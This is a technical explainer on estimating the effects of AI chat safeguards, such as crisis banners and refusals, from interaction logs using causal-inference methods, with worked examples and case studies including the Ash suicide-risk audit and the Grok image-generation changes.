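# Evaluating AI safeguards by resampling logged user interactions

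## What an interaction log records and what the effect of a safeguard means

Companies that run AI chat services apply safety measures, called safeguards, to some conversations. They may show a crisis banner beside a reply, have the model refuse a request, block an answer with a filter, or route the conversation to a different model. A model retrained to behave more safely is also a safeguard. Many services keep a log of the conversations, the safeguards that acted on them, what the model wrote and sometimes what happened next.

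Evaluating a safeguard means estimating how much harm it prevents (or causes) compared with what would have happened without it. The most direct method is an experiment that applies the safeguard to a random half of conversations. But a company may not want to withhold a crisis banner at random from people in distress, and often the log already exists by the time anyone asks whether the banner works. So analysts try to estimate the effect from the log by reweighting its rows, resampling them, or feeding old conversations to a new model. Most of the theory comes from epidemiology and online recommendation, two fields with long experience of learning from past decisions.

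### One row of a log

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe logged data using X for the context, A for the system's choice, and Y for the outcome. For a safeguard, A is 1 if the conversation received it and 0 if it did not, and X is everything known before the safeguard acts, including the conversation so far, a risk score, the country, and the time of day. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, add M for the model's output and U for the part of the user's state that the log does not record, such as mood or intent.

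Where M belongs depends on the safeguard. Jin and Syrgkanis study the choice between models and assume that it affects the outcome only through the text the user gets. That assumption suits a refusal, which is itself the text, but not a banner. Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, has a classifier that checks the user's messages separately from the chat model and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a suicide risk. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Simulations* that the banner can appear while the model continues with an ordinary therapeutic reply. The banner may therefore change what the person does whatever M contains, and an analyst who grades only the model's text will miss that effect.

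Ideally a row also includes the propensity, which is the probability that the policy then in force would apply the safeguard in this context. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a system built at Microsoft that makes automated decisions, such as which news article to show, and logs each one as (x, a, r, p). Here r is the reward, the paper's term for the outcome, and p is the probability of the action the system took. If a policy shows a banner in 80% of high-risk conversations, the propensity for that context is 0.8, so a row with the banner has p = 0.8 and a row without it has p = 0.2.

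The system should save this probability when it makes the decision. Later, an analyst can only estimate it from how often similar contexts received the safeguard, which works if X contains everything the policy used. Some public logs include the probability. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) describes about 26 million rows of item recommendations, each with the true probability that the policy would recommend that item.

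Public chat logs are poorer. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in deployed language models, lists the fields in two large collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a research demo where people pick a model and talk to it, has the text, the model's name, the language, the number of turns and moderation scores, but no timestamps and no user identifier. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that served OpenAI models, and adds a timestamp, a hashed IP address, the exact model version and the sampling settings. Neither list has an entry for a safeguard decision, let alone its probability. (A moderation score rates a piece of text. It does not tell anyone what the service did about it.)

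Even a log with all the right columns can hold the wrong values. Agarwal and colleagues found that editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock a story, overriding the automated choice, and that typical systems record only the override. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns of the same error. In a chat service, a later filter could similarly suppress a banner that the classifier had triggered. If the row records only the final state, it pairs the classifier's probability with a decision the classifier did not make.

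### Outcomes inside and outside the log

An analyst can determine some outcomes from the log, such as whether a reply contained dangerous instructions, whether the user rephrased a refused request, or whether a later message mentions self-harm. The log does not record what the user did after closing the app.

The Ash audit measured the system's behaviour. In 20,000 sampled conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury that the classifier had missed. The chat model had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The transcripts cannot establish whether any of those 77 users called a crisis line, and Stamatis and colleagues leave the effect on help-seeking to future outcome studies.

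Later messages sometimes reveal what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked for signs of real consequences, such as a user regretting having sent a message the AI drafted. They found signs of actions at odds with the user's own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. Both figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to say so. Privacy restrictions also limited the team to single transcripts, so they could not link a regret voiced in a new conversation a week later to the original one.

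This undercount probably differs with and without the safeguard, because a safeguard can remove the messages in which harm would have shown up. A banner that persuades someone to leave the chat and phone a hotline cuts those messages off, and a block that ends the conversation removes them altogether. Measured harm then falls because the messages are missing, whether or not anyone is better off. If the same share of harm went unrecorded in both groups, the comparison would be less distorted, since the difference between the groups would shrink but the ratio would stay the same.

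Delays in outcomes can also bias the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues note that if some actions produce feedback faster than others, the data will favour those actions. Their logger waits the same length of time after every decision before joining the outcome to it. For a chat log, that would mean looking for the outcome within a fixed window, such as the seven days after each conversation.

The grader, the model or person that decides whether a response counts as harmful, can also be biased. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an AI judge that systematically prefers long responses. Without unbiased human labels to check it against, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise. Similarly, if a grader for crisis conversations treats any reply with a hotline number as safe, a safeguard that inserts hotline numbers will score well regardless of what else the replies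 say.

### Potential outcomes and the two average effects

Suppose the outcome Y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Each conversation then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the safeguard and Y(0) without it. The safeguard's effect on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). No log can record this difference, because only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so analysts estimate average effects instead.

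The average treatment effect covers all conversations:

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

*Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) puts this in words as the average difference in outcomes between a world where everyone in the study population gets the treatment and a world where everyone gets the control condition. The average treatment effect on the treated covers only the conversations that actually received the safeguard. In the notation of *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* (2024), with A in place of that paper's T for treatment:

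$$\text{ATT} = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A = 1]$$

A company choosing between a banner on every conversation and no banner at all needs the ATE. If it already runs a banner and wants to know the effect of turning it off, it needs the ATT. The two can differ greatly when a safeguard goes mainly to risky conversations.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a service has logged 100,000 conversations, 90,000 of them low-risk and 10,000 high-risk. A crisis banner appeared in 10% of the low-risk conversations and 80% of the high-risk ones.

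| Risk group | Banner | Conversations | Harm rate | Conversations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 81,000 | 1% | 810 |
| Low | Yes | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| High | No | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| High | Yes | 8,000 | 10% | 800 |

The raw comparison does not adjust for risk. Harm occurred in 845 of 17,000 conversations with the banner (4.97%) and in 1,210 of 83,000 without it (1.46%), so the banner appears to more than triple the rate of harm.

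Yet in each risk group, the harm rate with the banner is half the rate without it. The raw comparison is misleading because nearly half of the conversations with a banner are high-risk, compared with about 2% of those without one. This is called confounding, which occurs when protected and unprotected conversations differ in a way that also affects the outcome. Frauen and colleagues describe the same problem in model routing, where the largest model can look like the worst because the router sends it the hardest queries.

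The remedy in this case is to compare within risk groups and then average over the mix of all conversations, 90% low-risk and 10% high-risk:

- with the banner everywhere: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%
- with the banner nowhere: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

The ATE is therefore a fall of 1.45 percentage points, and the banner halves harm.

The ATT is the average effect over the 17,000 conversations that got the banner. Without it, the 9,000 low-risk ones would have produced 90 cases of harm and the 8,000 high-risk ones 1,600, for a total of 1,690, or 9.94%. The log records 845. The banner again halves harm, but the reduction is 4.97 percentage points, more than three times the ATE, because high-risk conversations, where there was more harm to prevent, were more likely to get the banner.

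### The conditions behind the adjustment

The within-group calculation is an instance of a general formula. In *Positivity* (2022), Zivich, Cole and Westreich derive it for an average over a population:

$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A = a, X = x] \, P(X = x)$$

The left side is the average outcome if every conversation had A = a, which nobody observes. The right side uses two quantities that a log can provide, the average outcome among conversations with context x that actually had A = a, and the share of all conversations with that context. The derivation first splits the population by context, which is always valid. It then replaces all the conversations in each context with only those that had A = a, which requires assuming no unmeasured confounding and positivity. Finally, it replaces the potential outcome with the logged one, which requires the consistency assumption.

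**No unmeasured confounding** means that, among conversations with the same X, those with and without the safeguard would have had the same distribution of outcomes if neither group had received it, and also if both had. In the banner example, the 2,000 high-risk conversations without a banner must be comparable to the 8,000 with one. They would not be if the classifier caught people who state their intentions plainly but missed those who hint, and the two groups differed in how dangerous they were. Including "high-risk" in X would not help, since both groups have that label.

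No analysis of the log alone can confirm this condition, because a test would require observing both potential outcomes of the same case (*A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, 2023). Researchers can, however, compare a log-based estimate with a randomised experiment on the same population. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) did this for four Twitter features: personalised email notifications, personalised push notifications, a filter for low-quality notifications and an algorithmically ordered feed. Users could opt out of each feature, and between 1% and 10% did.

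For each feature, Milli and colleagues estimated the ATT from the randomised experiment, then again as an analyst with only a log would, by comparing users who kept the feature with users who had turned it off. For this comparison they tried the raw difference, matching on identical characteristics, regression and propensity weighting. Even though each study had millions of users, all the log-based estimates were far from the experimental result, and for every feature except the quality filter they had the wrong sign.

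The Twitter result is discouraging, but a classifier-triggered banner may be an easier case, because the classifier decides from the text of the conversation and a service can log everything it read. Twitter's users chose for themselves, for reasons the company could not see, so the result applies more strongly to safeguards that people switch on or off, such as an optional content filter.

**Positivity** means that every relevant context had a non-zero chance both of receiving the safeguard and of not receiving it:

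$$0 < P(A = 1 \mid X = x) < 1$$

The banner example meets the condition, with propensities of 0.1 and 0.8. If the banner had appeared in every high-risk conversation, the log would contain no rows from which to compute the 20% harm rate in the table, and the calculation would be impossible. Zivich and colleagues distinguish gaps that the policy makes inevitable, like this one, from gaps that arise by chance in a small sample. More data can fill only the chance gaps, and a deterministic rule for who gets the safeguard usually creates the inevitable kind. The ATT is somewhat less demanding than the ATE because it needs unprotected counterparts only for the conversations that received the safeguard, so it can still be estimated when some contexts never receive it.

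**Consistency** links the logged outcome to the potential outcome. *Semiparametric theory and empirical processes in causal inference* (2015) divides it into two requirements, that the treatment does not come in different versions and that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome.

In chat services, a log can record several interventions under one name. When Ash's classifier confirms a risk, it triggers the banner and puts the chat model into a special mode, with closer monitoring of its output, for up to five turns. A "banner" column in such a log therefore represents both the banner and the mode, and an estimate based on it measures their combined effect.

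Interference between conversations is harder to deal with, because people come back. In the Ash audit, one of the three conversations counted as failures involved a user who talked about self-harm and got no crisis resources in that session. The same user had received them seven days earlier and received them again three days later. A log with one row per conversation records A = 0 for this session, despite the earlier message. If that message helped, conversations with A = 0 look safer than they would without the safeguard, and the estimated benefit is too small. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) cautions that when one unit's treatment affects another, the usual conditions may no longer be enough to identify an effect.

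The natural fix is to group each person's conversations and treat the person as the unit. This requires knowing which conversations came from the same person, and LMSYS-Chat-1M provides no way to tell. For WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used hashed IP addresses as a substitute for users, after removing 677,000 conversations from addresses that looked like shared networks. This left about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. An address can still cover several people, and one person can use several addresses, so the paper presents its user-level results from WildChat with caution.

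### Three operations called resampling

Much of the work on logs is called "resampling", a word that covers three operations with different purposes. The literature does not distinguish between them. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (2023), for example, uses "resampling" and "bootstrap" interchangeably, while researchers who test language models use "resample" to mean asking a model for a new answer.

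In the standard bootstrap, as *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) defines it, the analyst draws whole rows with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recomputes the estimate on many such datasets, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate might have varied by chance. The bootstrap does not correct for confounding. In the banner example, bootstrapping the raw comparison would give an interval of 3.5 percentage points of extra harm, plus or minus roughly a third of a point, even though the banner reduces harm.

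*A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (2025) defines plasmode simulation as simulation in which bootstrap sampling from a source dataset supplies at least part of the data. One variant draws each context together with the treatment it received and generates only the outcome. Another draws the context alone and generates both the treatment and the outcome from models. Either way, the analyst writes the rule that produces the outcome and so knows the true effect. With the banner log, one could draw real contexts, generate harm under a rule in which the banner halves it, and check whether an estimator returns one half. This tests whether the estimator finds the right answer in data that resemble the log, but one cannot learn from it what the real banner did, because the outcomes are made up.

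Replay samples the opening parts of logged conversations, called prefixes, and regenerates the response. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that real users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then labels the replies, which gives an estimate of how often the new model would misbehave in the situations users actually create. Unlike the bootstrap and plasmode simulation, replay produces new model behaviour.

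However, replay produces only M, not Y. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation, which may not fully capture how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns. Jin and Syrgkanis likewise use replay only to find out what a model would have written, and they take the scores for those outputs from a randomised experiment. When the safeguard is a refusal or a retrained model, an evaluator can still learn most of what they want to know by grading the reply. Grading is close to useless for a banner, because the banner leaves the reply unchanged and any effect it has is on the person reading.

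## Observing deployed safeguards when a rule decides who receives them

To learn how a crisis banner affects its readers, an analyst needs outcomes for similar conversations with and without the banner. Most services do not produce such pairs, because a fixed rule shows the banner whenever a classifier's score passes a threshold. For example, Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. If the rule has no random element, the propensity, or probability of showing the banner, is 1 for every flagged conversation and 0 for every unflagged one.

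### Why more data cannot fill the gap

The rule applies the safeguard in every flagged context, so the log contains no unprotected conversations to average there. Zivich and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, because even an infinitely large log would not determine that average. A gap left by chance is only a failure of estimability, because a larger log could fill it.

An analyst cannot tell from the data alone which kind of gap they have. In one of their examples, 15 people in a sample share a certain combination of characteristics, and all 15 took the treatment. Such people may never be able to go untreated, or they may have a 1% chance of going untreated and the sample happened to include none who did. Telling these apart requires knowing how people came to be treated. For a safeguard, somebody usually knows this because engineers wrote the rule.

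Resampling does not help either, because a bootstrap draws its rows from the log. If the log has no high-risk conversations without a banner, none of the ten thousand resampled datasets will have any. The resulting interval may even look reassuringly narrow, because it reflects only the variation among rows in the log.

It is tempting to leave the classifier's score out of the context X, since flagged and unflagged conversations then appear to overlap. But the score predicts harm as well as deciding who gets the banner, so omitting it brings the confounding back. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes the general tension: the same variables serve both conditions, so adding one can reduce confounding while making positivity harder to satisfy. A deterministic threshold is the extreme case, in which including the score removes the confounding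 and the overlap together. (If the rule were only nearly deterministic, overlap would be thin, which makes estimates unstable but not impossible.)

### The Ash audit

A service can still check whether its rule fires when it should. Stamatis and colleagues did this for Ash, the mental health chatbot.

Ash's classifier works in two stages. A fast model first compares numerical representations of the user's messages and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, which produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flags. Only if it confirms a risk does Ash show the banner and switch the chat model into its closely monitored risk mode. Since the classifier works independently of the chat model, either can catch a risk that the other misses.

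The audit used 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from people who had consented to research use. A separate language model, the grader, read each conversation four times and judged each time whether it contained signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The grader flagged a September conversation if at least one of the four verdicts was positive, and a December conversation if at least three were. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed every conversation that the grader had flagged and the classifier had missed. They agreed in 97% of cases, and a third psychologist settled the rest.

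| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of those, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chat model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

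All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user's last message of the session was only "SH". In another, Ash urged the user to contact someone, and the user committed to doing so, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked with a user about an urge to self-harm without offering crisis resources, and the user then left a comment saying that the urge had gone away.

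That comment shows that delivering a safeguard is different from helping someone. The audit counts the conversation as a failure, although the user felt better after it, and counts 77 others as successes only because the chat model offered crisis resources.

An analyst also could not estimate the banner's effect by using the 80 conversations that the classifier missed as a control group for the 456 it caught. People in the missed group had often expressed themselves less directly, which is presumably why the classifier missed them. One Ash user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which the chat model interpreted correctly but the classifier failed to detect. The chat model also gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, so only three went without any crisis response.

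Stamatis and colleagues report two failure rates, 0.015% of all conversations (3 of 20,000) and 0.38% of those the grader flagged (3 of 800). Neither is the failure rate among people at risk. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, and 456 that they never reviewed because the classifier had already caught them. If all 456 involved real risk, the failure rate among the 536 flagged conversations with real risk was 0.56%. If some were false alarms, it was higher. With only three failures, all of these rates are very imprecise.

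The count of three failures depends on the grader's recall, the share of risky conversations that it flags. The psychologists did not read the 19,200 conversations that the grader left unflagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. If 20 of those conversations contained self-harm that the classifier had also missed, and half of those 20 got no crisis response, the total would be 13 failures instead of three.

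The published prompt gives some reasons to expect the grader to miss failures. It instructs the grader not to flag self-harm urges that the user is resisting with coping strategies, and to lean against flagging when a conversation is ambiguous and shows no worrying pattern. It also includes the fact that the detection system did not flag the session, which may bias the grader towards finding nothing. The stricter rule in December would also have excluded any failure that drew only one or two positive verdicts. The count of zero in December is therefore weak evidence that Ash had improved.

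Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, Ash's developer. The paper describes the three failures as edge cases rather than true misses. The company has an interest in a low failure count, which both the grader's prompt and the review rule affect. But the paper prints the prompt and the number of conversations at every step, so outsiders can see where the choices were made.

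### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that the service in the earlier example now shows its banner in every high-risk conversation and leaves everything else as it was:

| Risk group | Banner | Conversations | Harm rate | Conversations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 81,000 | 1% | 810 |
| Low | Yes | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| High | No | 0 | unknown | – |
| High | Yes | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

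The harm rate with the banner everywhere is still 1.45%. The rate with the banner nowhere now contains an unknown, the harm rate h that high-risk conversations would have had without it:

$$E[Y(0)] = 0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times h$$

Since h is a rate, it must lie between 0% and 100%. Harm without the banner therefore lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. Subtracting each figure from 1.45% gives the bounds on the ATE:

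- if every high-risk conversation would have ended in harm, 1.45% − 10.9% = a fall of 9.45 percentage points
- if none would have, 1.45% − 0.9% = a rise of 0.55 points

This range includes the true effect in the original example, a fall of 1.45 points, but it also includes zero. The range is 10 points wide because 10% of conversations have no unprotected counterpart, and logging more conversations would not narrow it. Zivich and colleagues list bounds of this kind among the remedies for a structural gap, citing Charles Manski's 1990 work.

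The bounds are much wider for the ATT, the effect that matters to a company considering turning the banner off. Of the 19,000 conversations that got a banner, the 10,000 high-risk ones have no comparable conversations without one. The log records 1,045 cases of harm among the 19,000. Without the banner, the 9,000 low-risk conversations would have produced 90 cases, and the high-risk ones anywhere from 0 to 10,000. The banner's effect on the harm rate therefore lies between a fall of 47.6 percentage points and a rise of 5.0.

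Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If clinicians were confident that no more than 30% of high-risk conversations would end in harm without a banner, the largest possible fall in the ATE would shrink from 9.45 points to 2.45. The banner would make no difference overall if h were 5.5%. Since the log shows 10% harm with the banner, a banner that does more harm than good overall would have to nearly double the harm rate in high-risk conversations. Many people would find that hard to believe, and this argument may persuade them more than the bounds do, but it rests on a judgement about banners that cannot be checked against the log.

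A statistical model will produce a single number instead of a range, which can mislead analysts. In low-risk conversations the banner cuts harm from 1% to 0.5%. A model that assumes the banner halves harm everywhere puts h at 20%, while one that assumes it removes half a percentage point everywhere puts h at 10.5%. Both models fit every row of the log perfectly, yet they imply reductions of 1.45 and 0.5 points. A more flexible algorithm does not solve the problem. When Zivich and colleagues estimated propensities with a random forest in their 15-person example, a minimum group size of ten produced usable numbers, but a minimum of five put the chance of going untreated at zero for the 15, so the calculation failed.

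Another remedy is to ask a question that the service can answer from its log. The log contains high-risk conversations with a banner and low-risk conversations with and without one, which is enough to estimate the effect of showing the banner to everyone. Under the current rule, 1,855 conversations in 100,000 end in harm. With the banner everywhere, 1,450 would, a fall of about 0.4 percentage points. The service still cannot estimate how much harm removing the banner would cause, because the log has no high-risk conversations without it.

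### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1 and the banner appears at 0.7. A conversation that scores 0.69 is probably much like one that scores 0.71, and a slightly different choice of words could have swapped them. Regression discontinuity uses this. It estimates the average outcome as the score approaches the threshold t from above and from below, and takes the difference:

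$$\text{effect at } t = \lim_{s \downarrow t} E[Y \mid S = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow t} E[Y \mid S = s]$$

The analyst fits one line to the cases just above the threshold t and another to those just below, often giving more weight to the closest cases, and measures the gap between the lines at t. The analyst also chooses how far from the threshold to look, called the bandwidth. A wide bandwidth includes conversations that differ in more than whether the banner appeared, while a narrow one leaves few conversations and makes the estimate noisy.

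The method assumes that average harm would vary smoothly with the score around the threshold, both with and without the banner, so any sudden jump there must come from the banner. This assumption fails if people can control their scores, for instance by avoiding phrases they have learned will trigger the banner. It also fails if something else switches on at the same score, as Ash's risk mode does. The log must also contain the raw score, not just whether an interaction was flagged.

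This estimate applies only to messages that score at the threshold. The banner might have no effect on someone whose message barely triggered it but a large effect on someone who has described a plan, or the reverse. Randomising the banner across a range of scores would let a service estimate its effect at more than one score.

If crossing the threshold makes the safeguard more likely but not certain, the analyst uses a fuzzy design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of cases treated. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the share treated by 40 percentage points and lowered the rate of harm by 2, the safeguard's estimated effect would be a fall of 5 percentage points among cases whose treatment depended on crossing. This design might suit Ash, because its first stage decides which messages reach the second, though perhaps few messages near the first stage's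 threshold go on to trigger a banner.

### The Facebook comment study

The clearest precedent comes from social media. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million public comments that adults in the United States posted on Facebook from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless readers changed their settings. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. A randomized experiment was hard to justify because it would have left harmful comments online.

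The design was fuzzy, because Facebook also acts on user reports and has other systems that can exempt a comment. For each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, then counted how many comments followed it and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each user over the following 7 to 28 days.

| Effect of deletion at the threshold | Estimate (95% interval) | Average just below the threshold |
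|---|---|---|
| Later comments, threads of up to 20 comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 27.7 |
| Later comments hidden or deleted, same threads | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
| User's later comments and posts, first offence, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | 13 |
| User's comments hidden or deleted, first offence, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.23 |

Part of the drop in rule-breaking reflects people commenting less, but deletion seems to have had an effect beyond that. After 28 days, the estimated effect on first offenders' total activity had shrunk to about two comments and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on rule-breaking remained, at −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09). In the shorter threads, rule-breaking also fell among people other than the author of the deleted comment. The researchers found no clear effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments.

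The researchers tested whether scores bunched just below the line, as they would if users had been adjusting comments to stay under it, and found no evidence of bunching. They also repeated the whole analysis on behaviour from before the comment, which deletion could not have affected, and found no significant differences. Slightly different bandwidths gave similar results.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behaviour, but they note that hiding might change behaviour at a different threshold and that it keeps the comment away from most readers in any case. Comments just below the deletion threshold were typically hidden rather than left alone, so the study compares deletion with hiding. The effect of deletion compared with no action could be larger. An AI service that shows a banner at one score and blocks the reply at a higher one would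 face the same problem when estimating the effect of blocking.

### Scores that change after the safeguard acts

No one seems to have published a regression discontinuity study of a chatbot safeguard, but researchers have recently used the method with other algorithmic scores. X publishes notes that users write to correct posts only if the notes score above 0.4. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) uses this cutoff to test whether publication keeps note writers contributing.

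A hospital study is closer to the case of a crisis banner. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a system at Stanford Hospital that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the system alerts the nurse and the doctor, who are supposed to meet and go through a checklist. At the threshold, the alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Only 963 of the 9,938 patients had scores close enough to the threshold to be included in this estimate, and with bandwidths above 9 points the interval included zero.

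The hospital had many scores for each patient, and Gallo and colleagues used the highest. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how this choice can mislead. Suppose a patient's score reaches 66, the alert goes out, and prompt care keeps the score from climbing to 80. The patient's maximum stays at 66, just above the threshold. A patient who reaches 64 and later climbs to 80 has a maximum of 80, which is too far above the threshold to be included in the comparison. The group just above the threshold therefore includes patients who were on course to become seriously ill, while the group just below excludes them.

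In one of Hait's constructed examples, a treatment that cuts risk by four percentage points appears to raise it by one. The alert in that example pushes some later scores down and others up, so the usual test for bunching at the threshold finds nothing wrong. Narrower bandwidths do not remove the bias. Using the first score in a fuzzy design does, provided that early and late alerts have the same effect. (Gallo and colleagues had noted that alerts could affect later scores, and saw no sign of it in their data. Hait does not reassess their result.)

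This problem is likely in chat services that score every message. A banner at the fifth turn may calm the user or make them guarded, and either reaction would change the scores from the sixth turn on. An analyst who summarises each conversation by its highest score would then include the banner's effect in the variable that is supposed to determine who gets the banner. Using the first message's score avoids this, because no banner has appeared yet.

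### Before and after a launch

Logs from before the safeguard launched often contain unprotected high-risk conversations. If the harm rate among high-risk conversations was 20% before the banner and 10% afterwards, attributing the drop to the banner requires assuming that everything else affecting harm stayed the same, but companies usually change several things at once.

Suppose the service also released a better model in the same week, and that the model alone would have cut harm by a quarter. High-risk harm would then have fallen to 15% without the banner, so the banner caused only half of the 10-point drop. Low-risk conversations without a banner might reveal this. If their harm rate fell from 1.33% to 1% at the same time, something other than the banner caused that fall. Using it to correct the estimate requires assuming that the new model reduced harm by the same proportion in both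 groups.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, shows how complicated a real launch can be. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, sampled 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. About half showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, and AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

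But X had also restricted image generation to paying subscribers after 9 January. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, verified users made 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterwards. This shift could in principle account for the entire drop. If 10% of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, a rate of about 61% among everyone else would produce the original overall rate of about half. Nobody has shown that these were the actual rates, and a filter may well have caused most of the drop, but the two totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing verified users' images from before and after the change would be a better test.

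Public attention was also changing. X announced its restrictions on 14 January after mounting criticism (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*), and criticism can change what people ask for. Some users may also have gone elsewhere. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, so a fall on X might overstate the overall fall.

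OpenAI has published a before-and-after estimate for a retrained model, the update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that replies falling short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations became 65% less common in recent traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) gives a range of 65% to 80% for the wider effort. A drop this large in the model's own undesired replies is unlikely to come mainly from a change in users. However, the estimate measures replies against OpenAI's own standards, and the effect on users remains unknown. For a later safeguard, which gives the model summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, OpenAI instead reported internal tests, in which safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.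 Shifts in traffic don't affect such tests, but the tests don't show how often these cases arise in real use.

A more careful before-and-after analysis uses the whole history instead of two averages. An interrupted time series for a yes-or-no outcome can take this form:

$$\text{logit}(p_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 D_t (t - t_0)$$

Here p is the rate on day t, the launch is on day t₀, and D is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ measures the existing trend, β₂ measures any immediate jump at launch, and β₃ measures any change in the trend afterwards. If harm had been falling steadily for months, someone comparing average rates before and after launch would attribute the whole decline to the banner, but in this model β₁ would account for most of it.

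*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) used such a model in a study of warnings aimed at people looking for child sexual abuse material on the dark web. It checked whether the rate of warnings shifted when the campaign began and found no clear jump (odds ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.13) or change in slope. A chat service could run the same check on the share of conversations its classifier flags. If that share jumped on launch day, the high-risk conversations before and after are probably not comparable. The statistical model cannot separate the effect of a banner from that of a new chat model released on the same day.

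All of this requires knowing which earlier conversations the rule would have flagged. Before the alerts went live, Stanford's system calculated scores without showing them to clinicians, so Gallo and colleagues could look for a jump at a score of 65 during that period. They estimated a rise of 2.7 points (95% interval −3.7 to 9.1), compared with the 10.4-point fall once alerts were on. A chat service could run its classifier for a few weeks before switching on the banner, or apply it afterwards to stored conversations, as long as it uses the same version and threshold.

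## Reweighting logged outcomes to estimate a different safeguard policy

If a service applies a safeguard to every high-risk conversation, an analyst has no unprotected ones to compare. But services often try a new safeguard on some users before giving it to everyone, or send requests at random to one of several models. Similar conversations then get different treatment, so an analyst can use the log to estimate how much harm would occur under a safeguard policy that the service has never run.

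### Where usable variation comes from

A staged rollout might turn a crisis banner on for a random 10% of users in the first week and a random 50% in the second. An A/B test keeps one random split throughout. A service with several models may pick one at random for each request. In each case the software draws a random number, so it can save the propensity along with the decision. (A rollout that goes country by country is much less useful, because users in different countries may differ in ways that affect harm.)

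The rollout shows why the log should include the propensity. Suppose a distressing news event doubles the harm rate in the second week. Most rows with a banner come from that week and most rows without one come from the week before, so an analyst who pools the two weeks would attribute harm from the event to the banner. The analyst can correct this error if the log includes the propensities, 0.1 in the first week and 0.5 in the second. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), a paper on learning better policies from logs, therefore assumes that every row of the log includes the propensity.

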